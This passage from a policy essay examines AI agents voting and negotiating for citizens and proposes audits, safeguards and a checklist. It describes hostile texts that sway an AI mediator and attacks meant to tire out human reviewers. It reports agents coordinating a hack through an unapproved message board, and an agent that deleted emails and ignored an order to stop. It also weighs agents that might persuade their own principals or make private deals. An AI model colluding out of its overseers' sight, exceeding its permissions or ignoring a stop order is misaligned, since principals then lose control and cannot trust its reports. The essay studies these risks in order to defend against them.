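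Groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable. When the hostile text argued for agreement, 79.2% of the ambiguous statements switched to agreement, compared with 58% of those that had expressed disagreement. So contested questions, where an attacker has the most to gain, are the easiest to attack. Attacks also moved statements more often towards the positions of right-wing unionist parties than towards those of left-wing parties that favour independence.

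The full set of defences also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. Gudiño-Rosero tested a limited range of hostile texts, and he warns that attackers can study any published detector to find a way around it. The mediator he tested reads people's opinions, but in a discussion among agents, a hostile text could reach every other participant's agent as well as the mediator. His results don't show how far the damage would spread there.

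An organiser can compare the direction of each statement with a count of the positions. If they differ, the organiser can rerun the process without one contribution at a time to find out whether a single contribution is responsible. Gudiño-Rosero suggests two further safeguards for future research. Participants could choose among summaries of the opinions before the model writes a consensus, so that they could reject a manipulated summary. Small local groups could also write their own statements first, so that one hostile text affects only one group.

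### Buying votes

A rich principal may prefer to pay for votes. The clearest evidence comes from Arbitrum, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on how to run it. The Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion* (2025) reports that somebody paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an election for an oversight committee. The seller was LobbyFi, which rents out votes that token holders don't want to use. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15% of the price of buying them. LobbyFi estimated that a seat was worth about 66 ETH to whoever won it.

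The candidate still lost the election. According to a later comment in *DAO Discussion*, the purchase lifted him into the top five but not the top three. He wrote that he hadn't asked for the votes and that disclosing them had probably hurt him. In *Governance Security*, participants discuss a second purchase, in which a group called blockful bought votes in another Arbitrum election to show that it could be done.

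The Foundation wanted to discourage the practice and raised the possibility of disqualifying bought votes. Most replies opposed a ban on the grounds that it would drive the trade into private deals. LobbyFi's sales were at least public, so other voters could respond. One participant proposed capping the number of bought votes any candidate can receive. Openness isn't much of a defence in a public election, where selling a vote is a crime, but a ban could still drive the trade into private deals.

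Delegates are an especially attractive target for vote buyers. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain organisations, points out that a few delegates often control many votes without owning the tokens behind them. They lose little if a bad decision makes the tokens worthless, so they may sell their votes for little. The operator of a popular political agent would be in a similar position if the agent handled the votes of a town where none of the operator's staff lived.

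The ballot in the Arbitrum election was secret, so the candidate couldn't check whether the votes he had heard about were for him. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) calls this protection coercion-resistance and defines it strictly to mean that voters should be unable to prove to anyone how they voted.

An agent's log removes the protection against vote buying and coercion, because Ruth can use it to show a buyer, or a landlord who threatens her, how she voted. Xia and colleagues describe research on verifiable computation, which would let an agent prove cryptographically that it acted correctly. Such proof would be very useful to both auditors and vote buyers. Current methods can't formally verify a large language model's reasoning, but a buyer only needs a reliable record of the vote.

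One safeguard is to let Ruth secretly replace her agent's vote until the polls close, so that the record she sold doesn't prove how she voted. But a buyer who holds the keys to her account, as Idena's puppeteers did, can stop her. *Open Problems in DAOs* also describes "dark DAOs", vote-buying systems that use secure hardware to hide who takes part and that, it says, defeat known protections. Until somebody solves this, agents shouldn't cast secret ballots. In votes where agents may take part, auditors can look for groups of principals who change their instructions just before a vote and change them back afterwards.

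### Paying for a better agent

Paying for a better agent is legal, and harder to object to than illegal manipulation. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between unequal access to agents, unequal quality and unequal numbers. A property company could buy the best model and send an agent to every planning consultation in the country, while a residents' group might have one weak agent or none.

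In Anthropic's market among its employees, people with a weaker AI model got worse prices without noticing. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them it randomly assigned people a stronger or a weaker model. Participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

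Participants could also compare their own results from all four versions without knowing which model had produced each one. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the stronger model's result and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to its results, so people with the weaker model couldn't make up for the disadvantage that way.

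These were friendly trades between colleagues, and nobody has measured the same gap in a political negotiation. But the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues found that some models gave their principals more influence than others. An organiser should therefore compare paid and free agents whose principals wanted the same thing, and check whether the results were closer to what the paying principals wanted. Allowing only one agent per principal would prevent anyone from gaining an advantage by using more agents, and having the town supply the model would remove much of the difference in quality between agents.

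*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could also reduce inequality, particularly the power online platforms have over their users. A residents' group that can't afford a planning lawyer may gain more from having a mediocre agent than it loses from the company having a better one.

### When a provider changes the model

If the town supplies one model to everybody, it depends on the company that makes the model. Suppose 40% of a city's agents run on one provider's model, and an update lowers support for the fare increase among those agents by 3 percentage points. The city's total falls by

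0.40 × 3 = 1.2 points

With 100,000 agents, 1,200 votes move from yes to no, which turns a result of 51,000 to 49,000 in favour into one of 50,200 to 49,800 against. If every agent ran on the model, the yes vote would fall by the full 3 points.

The provider may not intend any of this. An update that makes a model more cautious about taxes in general could have the same effect as a deliberate attempt to defeat the fare increase. It is well documented that models lean towards particular positions, as the Dutch chatbots did. The idea that a provider would tilt its model to win a vote is speculative, though its incentive to do so would grow with the number of votes that depend on the model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that even if everybody had equal access to the best systems, suppliers could gain influence by deciding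 which positions their models will argue for.

The city can detect whether an update favors one side by giving the same agents the same questions before and after it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents change their vote, 65 from yes to no and 35 from no to yes. The yes share has fallen by 3 percentage points. If the update favored neither side and the agents changed independently, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 200 updates. The test costs little to run, but the provider has to keep the old version available long enough for somebody to run it.

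The city should also refuse updates while a decision is under way and limit the share of agents that run on any one model. With a limit of 20%, the same update would move the total by 0.6 points. Gudiño-Rosero goes further and wants citizens to keep control of the models, code and data behind their agents. He mentions Apertus, an open model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, as a step in that direction.

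### Agents that change their principals' minds

A provider or anyone else who controls the instructions of Ruth's agent could also influence her vote by changing her opinion. If the agent talks her out of supporting night buses, records her new opinion and votes accordingly, it will pass every test of whether its votes match her views.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI can be in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

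The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered much less than quantity, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

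Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A single conversation long before a vote may therefore matter little. But a personal agent might talk to Ruth every week, including the day before she confirms her vote, and nobody in these experiments had a continuing relationship with the system that persuaded them. The systems also had instructions to persuade, whereas an honest agent would have instructions only to explain. The risk to principals is therefore an inference, but it is plausible because every explanation involves choosing which facts to mention.

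A tester could randomly assign residents to hear about the fare increase from their agent or to read a leaflet that both sides have approved, and then compare the two groups' opinions. If the agent's group consistently ends up closer to the model's own position, the agent is persuading residents as well as informing them. A designer can also have the agent record Ruth's view before it tells her anything, and show her both versions if her view changes. Limiting the length of the agent's messages would make it somewhat less persuasive, but Ruth would also learn less from it.

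### Governments

Gudiño-Rosero warns that a government could use agents to watch or control the citizens they are meant to represent, especially if a democracy becomes more authoritarian. It could do this without falsifying any votes, by reading the agents' notes to find its opponents, ordering a provider to restrict what agents may say, or denying its critics the proof of personhood they need to take part. He is describing a risk, not an actual case.

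He recommends that real systems use open-source models under state control, because commercial models may be biased or out of date. This would make a town less dependent on a company, but it would give more power to the government he warns about. Martinelli's suggestion that electoral authorities run citizens' digital twins has the same problem.

Measures against swarms could also be misused. Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to require constant monitoring for coordinated accounts, but they acknowledge that a government could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. They also note that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. If thousands of people instructed their agents on the same evening as part of a genuine protest, a detector could mistake them for a swarm, and some governments would have an interest in treating them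 as one.

An independent tester could invent pairs of citizens who are identical except that one supports the government and the other opposes it. If the opponents' agents refuse more requests, tone down more statements or fail more identity checks, the system isn't neutral. This test wouldn't reveal whether officials are secretly reading the notes, so the best protection is to collect fewer of them. Gudiño-Rosero points out that estimating what the public wants doesn't require a detailed profile of every citizen. He also proposes building agents for elected representatives from their public records where agents for citizens would be too hard to govern safely.

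*Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) proposes dividing authority over agents among several independent bodies. In a voting system, one body could run the identity checks, another could operate the models and a third could count the votes. A government that wanted to cheat would then have to control all three, unless controlling one was enough.

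### Coordination among the agents themselves

Agents might also work together in ways that none of their principals wanted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were not representing citizens, and it is unknown whether political agents would coordinate like this.

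Agents could make private deals if developers reward them for reaching agreement. Ruth's agent might give up the night buses in return for another agent's support on cycle lanes, settle this outside the official discussion, and then argue for the result as if the discussion had led to it. Both principals would read a sensible transcript that left out the reason for the outcome. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that large groups of agents may develop their own norms and abandon the limits their designers set, but this is a projection.

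An auditor can test whether the official discussion explains the votes by giving fresh copies of the agents the same notes and instructions, showing them only the official messages, and having them vote. If 60% of the copies support the final text but 85% of the original agents did, something outside the record probably influenced the originals. The auditor should repeat the test several times, because agents' votes also vary by chance. Agents that run on the same model may agree without communicating, but their copies would agree just as often, so the auditor wouldn't mistake this for coordination.

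To prevent secret coordination, the town can use ordinary software to block every channel except the official one and record all messages. Almeida and colleagues want people to lead the audits and each agent's objectives to be on record, so that responsibility can be traced to a person. They are wary of using more algorithms to supervise the agents, because each layer leaves less room for human judgement. However, people can't read every message in a town with 10,000 agents, so software will have to select some for them to read. The auditors should also read a random sample, because the software may miss the same things as the agents it supervises, particularly if it runs on the same model.

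## Reviewing, correcting and answering for agents

Tests before a vote won't catch every mistake, so Ruth also needs ways to find and undo her agent's errors after the vote. She has to be told what it did and why, and be able to correct it or withdraw its mandate. If the decision has already taken effect, she needs some remedy. These safeguards depend on people checking what their agents did, which they seldom do. Fewer than one in ten Habermolt users had ever revised an opinion their agent wrote.

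### The cost of looking

Suppose Ruth's agent takes 40 actions a week, such as comments, rankings and votes, and she needs two minutes to compare each one with her own view. Checking them all takes 80 minutes a week, or almost 70 hours a year, which is a lot to ask of someone who got an agent to save time. If she checks only five, picked at random, she spends ten minutes. If each action has a 10% chance of misstating her view, her chance of finding at least one mistake is

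1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

On average the agent makes four mistakes a week, and she finds one every two weeks. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one each week, she would need to make 22 checks a week, which would take 44 minutes.

These figures assume that she reads carefully. The best evidence on whether people do comes from software developers, whose coding agents ask permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic thinks many users click without reading. The figure also supports Anthropic's own decision to make automated review the default. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about coding agents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed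 a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust in the agent. If Ruth's agent saves each approval as a confirmed preference, its notes will fill up with opinions she never considered.

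*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Someone who gets five requests a day can read each one, but someone who gets 500 will probably be clicking "approve" automatically by the 300th, even if that request is harmful. An opponent can exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to hide a harmful action behind an innocent summary. For example, a lobby group could submit 50 trivial proposals in the week of the fare vote, so that the ranking that matters appears 37th in Ruth's list of notices.

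Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that writing rules in advance can weaken protection against overreach. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, another left these decisions to a model, and the rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

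The people with rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than those who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the study can't show which feature weakened the protection. But it gives Ruth little reason to rely on a mandate made up mostly of "ask me first".

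### What a notice should contain

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but a plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve. Ruth's agent could send her a plan each month, for example to support higher fares if night buses start first and to oppose any cut to school routes. It would then report only votes that depart from the plan or that the plan doesn't cover.

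*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises today's agents for presenting their processing on their own terms to users who are trying to get something done while supervising the agent. A notice for Ruth should start with the effect on her: "Your fare would rise by 20 cents in March." It should also state whether she can still undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission requests, and give any deadline for doing so.

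Ruth may need information from outside the action she is reviewing, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises for agents in general. Suppose the agent votes on Monday to raise fares for night buses, and on Thursday to move part of the bus budget to road repairs. Each vote matches something Ruth has said, but together they raise her fare and may leave too little money for the night buses. The notice about Thursday's vote should therefore mention Monday's.

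In their proposal for shareholders, Fulay and colleagues expect agents to explain their votes, especially surprising ones. But Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect how it reached its answer. The agent should therefore cite the entry in its notes that it relied on, so that a tester can delete that entry and rerun the vote several times. If the vote never changes, the entry probably made no difference, and the agent's explanation was probably wrong.

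### Finding mistakes with less effort

Ruth is more likely to find a mistake in her ten minutes if software picks the actions she checks. Each week, Habermolt emails users about the action that a language model has rated most likely to misrepresent them. Suppose a model picks five actions for Ruth, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for an action picked at random. Her chance of finding a mistake rises from 41% to 83%. But Habermolt's model compares each action with the agent's notes, so it will miss a vote that matches a mistaken note. If Ruth checks three actions picked by the model and two picked at random, her chance is 72%, and she can also find mistakes caused by the notes.

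An agent can also ask before it acts. American agency law sometimes requires a human agent with unclear instructions to check with the principal. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to do the same. Answering a question takes Ruth less time than reviewing the agent's work because it concerns one doubtful point, but the agent won't ask when it is wrong but confident.

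A waiting period gives a citizen time to object before her agent's action takes effect, provided it is at least as long as the gap between her reviews. If she reads her notices every Sunday, a two-day wait lets her stop only about two votes in seven, while a week's wait lets her stop any of them. A week's delay matters little in a consultation, but it could ruin a negotiation if the other side has a deadline.

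An expiry date works even if Ruth never checks on her agent, because the mandate ends unless she renews it. Suppose 1% of mandates go out of date each month because people move, change jobs or change their minds. After five years without renewal, 45% would be out of date. With yearly renewal, the share stays below 12%. Under agency law, authority ends once the agent should realise that the principal would no longer agree. A fixed date is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The drawback is that people who are too busy to renew lose their agents. Ruth may also renew without thinking, so the agent could first ask her how she would have voted on two or three recent decisions, without showing her how it voted.

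An independent body can estimate how often agents misrepresent their principals overall, which no single principal can do. Suppose 10,000 residents' agents take 400,000 actions a week. The body picks 400 actions at random and asks the resident behind each one whether it represents her. This takes residents about 13 hours in total, compared with nearly 1,700 hours if each of them checked five actions. If residents say that 40 of the 400 actions misrepresent them, the error rate across all 400,000 is probably between 7% and 13%.

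The sample directly corrects only 40 of roughly 40,000 mistakes, but the town can use it to decide when to suspend a model or recheck a vote. The people the agents represent have to do the judging, because outsiders may not agree with each other. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

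The Collective Intelligence Project doubts that feedback after the fact can steer a large system of agents, because small misreadings compound as agents react to each other. It wants continuous tests for gaps in what an agent knows about its principal. Anthropic similarly concludes from its data on coding agents that oversight will require new ways to monitor agents in use. In the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months.

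A town should probably start with expiry dates and independent samples, since neither requires Ruth to remember anything. It can then add waiting periods for binding votes and reserve her remaining attention for the riskiest actions.

### "My agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind"

When Ruth corrects a vote, she may mean that the agent misunderstood her or that she has changed her mind. Low and colleagues note that Habermolt can't distinguish the two, and suggest asking users which they mean when they make the correction.

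If a citizen has changed her mind since her agent voted, the agent represented her correctly at the time. It should record the new view with a date, keep the old one in the history, and act on the new one from then on. Her earlier votes should stand, as they do for anyone who regrets a vote.

If the agent misunderstood Ruth, the same mistake may have affected other votes. On Habermolt, users have to find and fix those votes themselves, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. Low and colleagues propose splitting the agent's memory into separate entries, each linked to the contributions it shaped. Ruth could then correct "opposes bus spending" once and get a list of the 14 comments and votes that relied on it.

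While a consultation is open, software can replace a wrong ranking and recount. Correcting a vote after it closes is harder, because people on the losing side have a reason to blame their agents. The organiser should compare the disputed vote with the agent's notes and interview as they stood when it voted. If Ruth had said "only once the night buses are running" and the agent voted yes without that condition, it made a mistake. If it guessed without asking her, the organiser should count that as the agent's mistake too.

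Suppose a housing association's 10,000 members vote through agents on a repair contract, and it passes by 5,100 to 4,900. If 60 members show that their agents wrongly voted yes, the corrected count is 5,040 to 4,960, so the association can correct the record and keep the result. If 150 members show this, the count becomes 4,950 to 5,050, a majority against the contract.

Even so, the association should ask its members to vote again, this time personally, rather than announce the opposite result. Opponents of the contract had more reason to check their votes than supporters did, so there may be just as many mistaken votes against it that nobody has reported. A new vote is possible only if the association hasn't signed the contract yet, so a binding vote needs a period for challenges before it takes effect. The designer should also decide beforehand how many proven mistakes will trigger a new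 vote.

### Withdrawing the mandate

Under agency law, a principal can revoke an agent's authority. With software, telling the agent to stop may not be enough. Yan recounts how an agent told to "confirm before acting" began deleting a safety researcher's emails and ignored her order to stop. Agents that stay within their permissions can still go too far. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request, even if she objected to the goal itself.

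Withdrawal therefore has to work outside the language model. The software that holds the agent's passwords and keys should cancel them, so the agent can no longer post, sign or vote. Kolt discusses agents that create other agents to do part of their work, and cancellation has to cover those too. Any vote that isn't final should lapse, and the other side in an open negotiation should hear at once that the offer no longer stands.

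Ruth may want to delete the agent's notes when she withdraws its mandate, but they are the evidence in any dispute about its votes. The operator could lock the notes until the last deadline for challenging those votes has passed, then delete them.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents do better than research proposals at letting users change permissions over time. But they enforce those permissions through repeated prompts or an automatic reviewer that users may have little control over.

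### Auditing a secret ballot

Ruth can correct a vote only if she can see it, and an auditor needs a record to check. In a public election, the same record would let her prove her vote to a buyer or to someone who threatens her.

Cryptography can solve part of this problem. Some voting systems publish a list of encrypted ballots. With a suitable form of encryption, anyone can combine them into an encrypted total without opening any of them:

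E(1) × E(0) × E(1) = E(2)

Here E means "the encryption of", 1 is a yes and 0 is a no. Several officials each hold part of the key, and together they decrypt only the total. Each ballot comes with a mathematical proof that it contains a 0 or a 1, so nobody can cast a vote worth 50. Ruth can check that her encrypted ballot is on the list, and anyone can check the addition.

The encryption also mixes a random number into each ballot, so that two yes votes look different. Anyone who has that number can prove what the ballot contains, so the voting software has to destroy it before the agent can copy it into a log. Ruth can check that the software encrypts votes correctly by having it prepare several ballots, then opening all but one and discarding those she opened. The software has to finish every ballot before she chooses which to open.

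All these checks start from the ballot, so they don't cover the earlier step in which the agent turns its notes on Ruth into a yes. They would confirm that the vote was counted correctly even if Ruth never wanted it. A proof that a particular model produced the vote from particular notes wouldn't help either, because the proof would still be valid if the model had misunderstood Ruth.

Another technique gives Ruth a proof of her vote that she could have forged. It convinces her, because she knows she didn't forge it, but it wouldn't convince a vote buyer or an election official. She could therefore discover that her agent voted wrongly and have no way to prove it.

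Auditors could leave the real ballots sealed and test copies of the agents with mock ballots on other questions. They would compare the copies' answers with the principals' own to learn how accurate the agents are in general, but they wouldn't learn whether Ruth's agent voted correctly on bus fares. In a public election, this is another reason for her to cast the vote herself. Shareholder meetings and open consultations don't always need secret ballots, so agents there can keep full records.

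### Who answers for a harmful result

Suppose an update makes the model behind the housing association's agents favour the lowest bid, whatever members have told it about quality, and the agents approve the repair contract as a result. The builder goes bankrupt halfway through the work, and the association loses €400,000. The members, the model's provider, the association that ran the vote and the housing regulator that allowed agents' votes to count could each blame the others.

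Punishing the agent would achieve nothing. Kolt explains that penalties deter people because people care about their money, freedom and reputation. A developer could make an agent care about such things, but the agent would then have interests that might conflict with its principal's. AI agents also often fail because they aren't competent at a task, and a penalty wouldn't make them more competent.

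Under agency law, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises it, an agent's acts on its principal's instructions bind the principal, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. The law assumes that the agent is a person or an organisation, so Kolt draws ideas from it rather than applying it directly to software. A principal can also be liable for carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent, but only for foreseeable harm, and few members could have foreseen what the update would do.

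If liability depends on control, operators could also escape it by failing to control their programs, as Matthew Oliver warns in a passage Kolt quotes. Similarly, a member who read every notice might seem more responsible for the contract than one who never opened any.

Kolt would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The provider could have tested the update and can probably afford to pay. The association accepted the update just before a vote, and the regulator could have required a test. Ruth controlled one agent out of 10,000, so she should answer only for her own part, for example if she lied in the interview or ignored a direct question about the bids.

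Kolt also raises the idea of presuming that an agent was disloyal unless it can justify how its action served the user. In the association's case, the provider would have to produce the records, which is fair because the members can't inspect the model. Explanations the agent writes afterwards shouldn't be enough.

Strict standards can backfire. Kolt warns that if the law expects more of specialised agents, large companies may avoid building them and leave the work to smaller firms with fewer resources. A large company could sell a general assistant, forbid its use for voting in the terms of use, and leave political agents to a start-up that could never repay €400,000. An organiser can guard against unpaid losses by requiring insurance. Fulay and colleagues describe the law on fiduciary responsibility as uncertain even for shareholder votes.

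Some harmful results don't come from any one agent's mistake. Almeida and colleagues argue that AI agents act as institutions as well as actors, because they help set the rules under which they and others act. Suppose the association's agents drew up the shortlist of builders before voting on it, and left out the only reliable one. Every agent could then vote exactly as its principal wished and the result would still be bad. The association should answer for that, because it let the agents choose the options.

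Some harms call for a new decision more than compensation. If agents' votes lead a council to close a school, for example, only the council can give parents that new decision. The council should defend the closure as its own decision, without citing the model or the number of residents whose agents agreed.

### A checklist for a proposed system

Anyone deciding whether to approve a system of representative agents can ask for the evidence in this table, and should insist on all of it if the vote is binding.

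| Question | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Why use agents for this decision? | A comparison with what would happen otherwise, such as low turnout or a citizens' assembly |
| What may an agent do? | The written mandate, and a demonstration that ordinary software blocks actions outside it |
| Do agents know their principals' views? | Accuracy on answers the agents haven't seen, for each group and for people who disagree with the model's defaults |
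| Do agents make the same mistakes? | The agents' yes share minus the principals' yes share on each test question |
| Is the result as good for the principals? | A randomised trial with the real mechanism, including agents that know nothing about their principals and the ratings of the least satisfied people |
| Can participants cheat? | Results of test attacks with false rankings, near-copies of proposals, hostile text and fake residents |
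| What happens when the model changes? | The same questions before and after each update, and a ban on updates during a decision |
| Does anyone find the mistakes? | The share of principals who open notices and make corrections, and the error rate in an independent sample |
| Do corrections reach past actions? | A demonstration that starts from one wrong note and finds every action that relied on it |
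| Can a principal stop her agent? | A test withdrawal that cancels its keys, its pending votes and any agents it created |
| When can people reopen a decision? | A period for challenges and a number of proven mistakes that triggers a new vote, both fixed in advance |
| Does the ballot stay secret? | An outside expert's failed attempt to prove a vote from the agent's log, or a rule that agents never cast secret ballots |
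| Who answers for harm? | A signed agreement on who pays for which failure, proof of insurance, and a named official who will defend the decision |
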